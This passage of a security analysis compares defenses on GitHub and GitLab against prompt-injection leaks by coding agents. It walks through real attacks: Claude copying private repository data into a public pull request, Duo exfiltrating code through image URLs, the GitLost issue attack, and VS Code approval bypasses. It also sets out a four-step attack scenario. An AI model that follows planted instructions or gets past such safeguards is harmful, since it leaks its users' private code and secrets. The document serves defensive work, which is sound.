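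Invariant Labs recommended a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Software that enforces the rule compares the repository named in each request with the one in the previous request, and stops the agent if they differ. This would have blocked the leak when Claude moved from the game's repository to a private one. Invariant Labs sold a product that enforces such rules, but a user can get a similar result with a token that gives access to only one repository.

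GitHub seems not to have replied publicly; the blogger akhilesharora, in *Exfil through an approved tool*, looked for a response and found neither one nor a CVE. GitHub (2025) did announce in August 2025 that its MCP server would scan requests involving public repositories for secrets. The server can stop an agent from pasting a password or key into a public pull request if the scan recognizes its format. Salaries and source code have no such format, so the scan wouldn't have caught what Claude published.

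On GitLab, data leaked by a different route. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* reports that GitLab's chat assistant, Duo, followed instructions hidden in merge requests, commit messages, issues, comments and source code. Duo had the same permissions as the person using it, so instructions in a public project could make it read a private one. In the demonstration, a user asked an ordinary question about a public file, and Duo fetched code changes from a private merge request.

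Duo put the code in the web address of an image in its answer. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent that address to the researchers' server, so the code leaked without Duo posting it anywhere on GitLab. GitLab's page displayed Duo's answers as they arrived and could render part of an answer as HTML before the rest was there. The page's safety filter removed scripts but allowed images. Legit Security said the same method could expose confidential issues, including reports of unfixed vulnerabilities.

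The researchers reported this to GitLab in February 2025. According to Legit Security, GitLab acknowledged the injection and the display problem and confirmed it had fixed both. Duo no longer displays images or forms that point to domains outside gitlab.com. Data can't leak through them even if a model follows a planted instruction, so this fix is more dependable than the one for injection. It doesn't reduce what Duo can read, though.

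GitLab's statement from that summer, *Securing AI together* (2025), concerns a different report. In it, GitLab's head of application security wrote that hidden instructions could lead an AI system to give bad advice or, in some cases, act on its own. GitLab had added protections before its agent platform entered public beta in July.

### Choosing what an agent can read

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) moved to public preview on June 11, have a setting called `allowed-repos`. It limits which repositories the agent can read with its GitHub tools. GitHub listed these values in May 2026:

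| Value | What the agent can read |
|---|---|
| `current` | The repository where the workflow runs |
| `public` | Public repositories only |
| A list of names or patterns, such as `acme/*` | The repositories that match |
| `all` (the default) | Everything the workflow's token can read |

The `allowed-repos` setting defaults to `all`, but a new workflow's standard token can read only the current repository and public ones. To let a workflow on acme/sdk read acme/billing, someone has to supply another token or a GitHub App. If a company does this for one task with a token that covers the whole organization, and leaves `allowed-repos` at `all`, the agent can read every private repository in the organization.

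A pattern can also be too broad. In its guide to automated maintenance, GitHub recommends `allowed-repos` for preventing unnecessary reads and gives `myorg/*` as an example. For acme, that would be `acme/*`, which covers both acme/sdk and acme/billing. To exclude acme/billing, acme would have to name only acme/sdk or use `current`.

Restricting an agent's token is safer than restricting its tools, because GitHub then refuses requests to other repositories no matter which program makes them. A fine-grained token can limit access to selected repositories, but this takes more work, since someone has to create a token for each combination of repositories and replace it when it expires.

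GitLab's group limit on flows protects Sam's other client but doesn't separate acme/billing from acme/sdk. Acme could separate them by moving its public projects to their own top-level group. A flow in the public group then couldn't read acme/billing, and a flow in the private group couldn't write to acme/sdk. But Acme would have to manage two sets of members and settings.

GitLab also suggests turning off flow execution to keep Duo away from a particular group or project. That should stop flows from running in acme/billing. It is less clear whether it stops a flow that starts in acme/sdk from reading acme/billing, or whether it affects Dana's chat agent at all. Leaving the service account out of acme/billing protects the project from flows more reliably, because composite identity then blocks the request.

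### GitLost and GitHub's change of July 2026

In July 2026, the security company Noma showed that an overly broad token in GitHub Agentic Workflows can expose private repositories. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the attack, which Noma called GitLost. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. Its agent read the issue's title and text and posted a public comment in reply, but it could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. An issue written by an outsider got the agent to copy private data into its comment.

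This leak is almost the same as the one Invariant Labs demonstrated 14 months earlier, except that no user was present to approve anything. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the researchers considered it impossible to fix in code and that GitHub hadn't documented it. GitHub needs only ordinary code to stop an agent that works in public from reading private repositories, although the researchers are probably right that no patch can make a model ignore every planted instruction.

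In June, GitHub's workflows still didn't enforce secrecy labels, so, as GitHub Next acknowledged, integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

The gateway's label matching also had a weakness. Each output channel has a list of labels it accepts, and according to GitHub's *MCP Gateway*, the list depends on which repositories the agent may read. If acme allows a workflow to read acme/billing, the channel accepts data from acme/billing, and if the workflow may read everything, the channel accepts everything. The labels match even if the channel leads to a public issue.

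By July 12, GitHub had added two protections based on visibility. When a workflow runs in a public repository, the gateway now limits the agent by default to reading public repositories, whatever its token allows. By default, the gateway also checks the visibility of the place an agent writes to. If the reading limit works as described, it would have stopped GitLost when the agent tried to open a private repository. GitHub's description of the change doesn't mention GitLost.

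Some companies need the access that this default removes. GitHub's *feat* (2026), the pull request that added a way to opt out, lets maintainers exempt particular MCP servers from the check on writing or switch off both protections with `private-to-public-flows: allow`. GitHub rejects the second option for workflows in strict mode. A maintainer who leaves strict mode to use it would recreate the conditions for GitLost.

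These protections cover only what passes through the gateway. If an earlier step in the workflow copies acme/billing to the runner, the agent may be able to read the copy there. Dana's assistant on a laptop doesn't use the gateway, so the reading limit doesn't apply to it either.

### What a firewall can stop

A network allowlist prevents an agent from sending data to any address that isn't on the list. GitHub Agentic Workflows and Copilot cloud agent both have such a firewall. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* describes a similar control from March 2026. Maintainers list the permitted addresses in a file in the project, so branch protection and merge request approval apply to changes to that file. If the project uses those protections, Oz can propose a new address but can't add it without a maintainer's agreement.

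An allowlist is good at stopping an agent from contacting an attacker's server directly, but it couldn't have stopped either leak from May 2025. Claude published the private data in a pull request on GitHub, which any agent working there has to be able to reach. Guan got credentials past Copilot's firewall in an ordinary commit for the same reason. Duo's image request came from the user's browser, which isn't behind the agent's firewall.

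Copilot cloud agent also pushes its changes to a single branch of the repository where it is working, which keeps a bad change out of the main branch until someone merges it. In a public repository, anyone can read that branch as soon as Copilot pushes it, so the limit doesn't keep anything secret.

### Safe outputs

GitHub Agentic Workflows also control what an agent can post on GitHub itself. GitHub's *Under the hood* calls this system "safe outputs". It works as follows:

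1. The workflow's author lists the kinds of change the agent may make, such as adding comments, and can limit their number. An agent might be allowed three pull requests per run.
2. While the agent runs, it can read from GitHub but not write to it. The system stores the changes it proposes.
3. After the agent has finished, ordinary software discards anything the author didn't allow. It also checks the text and removes secrets and other unwanted content, such as web addresses.
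4. GitHub carries out the changes that remain.

GitHub designed the system assuming that the agent will misuse whatever it can reach, so it also keeps credentials away from the agent. The gateway holds the GitHub token, and a separate proxy adds the key for the model to each request. Because the agent never has the token, it can't publish it, which makes the kind of theft that Guan demonstrated much harder. GitHub acknowledges a trade-off, because coding agents need compilers and other tools from the machine they run on. The system gives them a read-only view of the machine with selected parts hidden, and someone has to choose those parts correctly.

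GitLost got through because the agent had permission to comment. One comment is within the limit, and the software that removes secrets would find none in private code unless someone had left a password there. Safe outputs can prevent floods of comments, unwanted pull requests and unplanned kinds of changes, but they can't detect whether an allowed comment contains something private.

An author can close this gap by allowing only labels from a fixed list, because the choice of a label can reveal very little. But the agent then can't ask Oz for a missing version number or explain why it closed a report, which is much of what makes a triage agent useful.

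### Do GitLab's limits protect a flow?

GitLab says in its risk table that sandboxing, scope restrictions and tool limitations break the lethal trifecta for flows. An example on the same page shows how a flow could still leak a secret. An outsider hides an instruction in a merge request on a public project, and GitLab's scanner misses it. A developer then assigns the review agent to the merge request. The agent reads an access token from the pipeline's environment and posts it in a review comment, where the outsider can read it.

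None of the three limits necessarily prevents this. The sandbox blocks outside traffic, but the comment goes to GitLab. The scope restriction keeps the flow's writes inside the top-level group, but the public project is in that group. Tool limitations would prevent it if the flow couldn't read the environment or couldn't comment. But GitLab assumes in its table that agents and flows have access to every available tool, so the table's verdict shouldn't depend on those limitations.

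GitLab has one more safeguard in flows, a program called Gitleaks that redacts secrets. It might catch the token, but source code from acme/billing would be harder to recognize, as with GitHub's scan.

GitLab's claim holds for a group that contains only private projects, if the sandbox works and nobody outside the group can read what the flow writes, but not for a group like acme, which has both public and private projects.

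### Tool rules and their default

GitLab also lets the owner of a top-level group set a rule for each tool. "Always Allow" runs the tool without asking, "Always Ask" waits for the user's approval, and "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent. Project maintainers can make a group's rule stricter but not looser. If GitLab can't look up the rules because of a persistent error, the agent gets no tools. In June 2026, the feature was in beta for paying customers.

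GitLab's *Agent tool governance* gave two different defaults that month. Its table listed "Always Ask" as the default for tools that write or delete and "Always Allow" for tools that only read. Further down, the page stated that a tool with no rule at any level "defaults to Always Allow".

The evidence better supports asking as the default for tools that write or delete. GitLab's plan for the feature lists the same defaults as the table. In August, GitLab's *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform* traced how the code handled a command-running tool and showed that it fell back to asking when it found no rule in the place it checked. The sentence about "Always Allow" therefore looks like a mistake, at least for tools that can change something.

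More seriously, the same investigation found that GitLab applied the rules for web sessions to sessions on a user's own machine, even though owners could set separate rules for each. If acme's owner denied a tool only on local machines, an agent in Dana's editor could still use it. The program on Dana's machine could also, in principle, mark a tool as approved when the owner had required GitLab to ask first.

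GitLab wrote a fix that applies the local rules and prevents a user's program from loosening them. As of August, according to GitLab's *duo_workflow_local_tool_governance*, the fix was behind a feature flag that was off by default. An owner who relies on these rules should deny the agent a harmless tool and check that it can't use the tool in either an editor or the terminal.

It is also unclear how "Always Ask" works in a flow. GitLab says the rules apply to flows, but its June table of controls lists human approval as not applied to them. In GitLab's *UX Proposal*, the user would approve a flow's tools once, before it starts. GitLab expected the vast majority of flows to need this approval, since most write something. Dana would have to approve the tools before the flow had read Oz's issue, without seeing what it was going to post, and in a nightly run there would be no user to ask.

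### Approval in practice

Approving each write separately gives Dana a better chance to notice a leak, but Dana would have to read every proposed comment and recognize the billing code in it. People don't keep this up for long. When Invariant Labs ran its attack, Claude Desktop asked for approval by default, but many users had already chosen to always allow their tools and had stopped watching what the agent did.

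GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, from August 2026, calls repeated approval requests unnecessary friction and proposes a file where users can record permanent approvals. An administrator's rules would override the file. Permanent approval is reasonable for a command that runs tests, but it would be risky for a tool that posts comments, because Dana would be approving later comments without knowing what they contained.

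Some actions may also escape approval because nobody thought of them as dangerous. In GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, a GitHub researcher describes three attacks on Copilot in the editor VS Code. The editor let Copilot read files without asking, since approving every action would be "tedious", and asked before actions it considered sensitive. The researcher got past this arrangement in three places:

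- The editor skipped the question for trusted websites, but a flaw in its check let other addresses pass as trusted. A planted issue could make Copilot send a GitHub token to one of them.
- A small browser, meant for testing websites on the user's own machine, could also open outside addresses without approval.
- Users could accept or undo Copilot's edits, but the files had already changed on disk. An edited settings file could start a program before the user had made a choice.

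The editor's developers now require approval for new web addresses and have stopped the agent from editing files outside the workspace. GitLab recommends letting an agent read widely but write only to the user's machine, so that the user can review the result before publishing it. This review helps prevent leaks, but the third attack shows that an agent may do damage before the review if it can change files that other programs load automatically.

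GitLab's alternative is to let an agent write widely but read only local files. GitLab considers local files trusted, private sources that attackers can't use. That is too optimistic if Dana has checked out Oz's merge request or installed a package from strangers, because the local files then include text that Oz or the strangers wrote.

### Can a summary carry an instruction?

GitLab's design separates a reader agent from a writer agent, but the reader's summary can still carry an instruction or private text to the writer. GitLab's sample code puts the reader's final answer into the writer's prompt as ordinary text, without checking it. GitLab tells the reader never to treat the merge request as instructions, but the model may still follow instructions it finds there.

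The sample doesn't demonstrate that the split prevents theft of the pipeline token, although GitLab presents it as the solution. In GitLab's example, the agent read the token using a tool for running commands, and neither the "secure" nor the "vulnerable" version of the sample has such a tool. Removing that tool would protect the token with or without a second agent.

A stricter version would have the reader choose from fixed answers, such as a type of problem, a severity and a line number. Ordinary software could turn these into a comment without a second model. The answers would leave little room for an instruction or private code, but the review would lose the explanations developers need to judge whether the agent is right. When GitHub published its work on VS Code, it was still only experimenting with two-model designs.

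### One attempt on acme/billing

Suppose Oz tries to obtain acme's billing code in four steps:

1. Oz opens an issue on acme/sdk that contains a planted instruction.
2. An agent working for acme reads the issue and follows the instruction.
3. The agent reads code in acme/billing.
4. The agent posts the code in a comment on acme/sdk.

The table shows what each control would do, on whichever platform offers it, if the filters failed and the agent reached step 3.

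| Control | Does it stop the leak? | Cost to acme |
|---|---|---|
| Token or tools limited to acme/sdk | Yes, at step 3 | The agent can't check how the billing code uses the SDK |
| One repository per session | Yes, at step 3 | No task can involve two repositories |
| GitHub's July 2026 reading limit for public repositories | Yes, at step 3, if the agent reads through the gateway | Workflows on acme/sdk lose access to private code unless someone opts out |
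| GitLab's top-level group scope | No, because both projects are in acme | None |
| Separate GitLab groups for public and private projects | Yes for flows, at step 3 | Two sets of members and settings |
| Network allowlist | No, because the comment stays on the platform | Someone has to maintain the list |
| Safe outputs that include comments | No | Someone has to list the permitted changes |
| Safe outputs limited to fixed labels | Yes, at step 4 | The agent can't reply to anyone |
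| Secret scanning | Only if the code contains a recognizable secret | Occasional false alarms |
| Approval of each write | Only if Dana notices the billing code | An interruption for every write |
| Separate reader and writer agents | Not if the reader can open acme/billing | A second model to run, and possibly a worse review |

The controls at step 3 are the most reliable because the agent never obtains the code. They are also the ones that get in the way when a task involves both projects, such as when Dana wants to know whether a bug that Oz reported affects billing.

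For that task, acme can run the agent from acme/billing instead. On GitHub, the standard token for a workflow in acme/billing can read that repository and any public one, so the agent needs no broader credential. If the agent can post only in acme/billing, Oz can't see the result, so Dana has to write the public reply by hand. Acme should also set a minimum integrity level, because GitHub applies none by default in a private repository. Without one, Oz's text could still mislead the agent about the bug.
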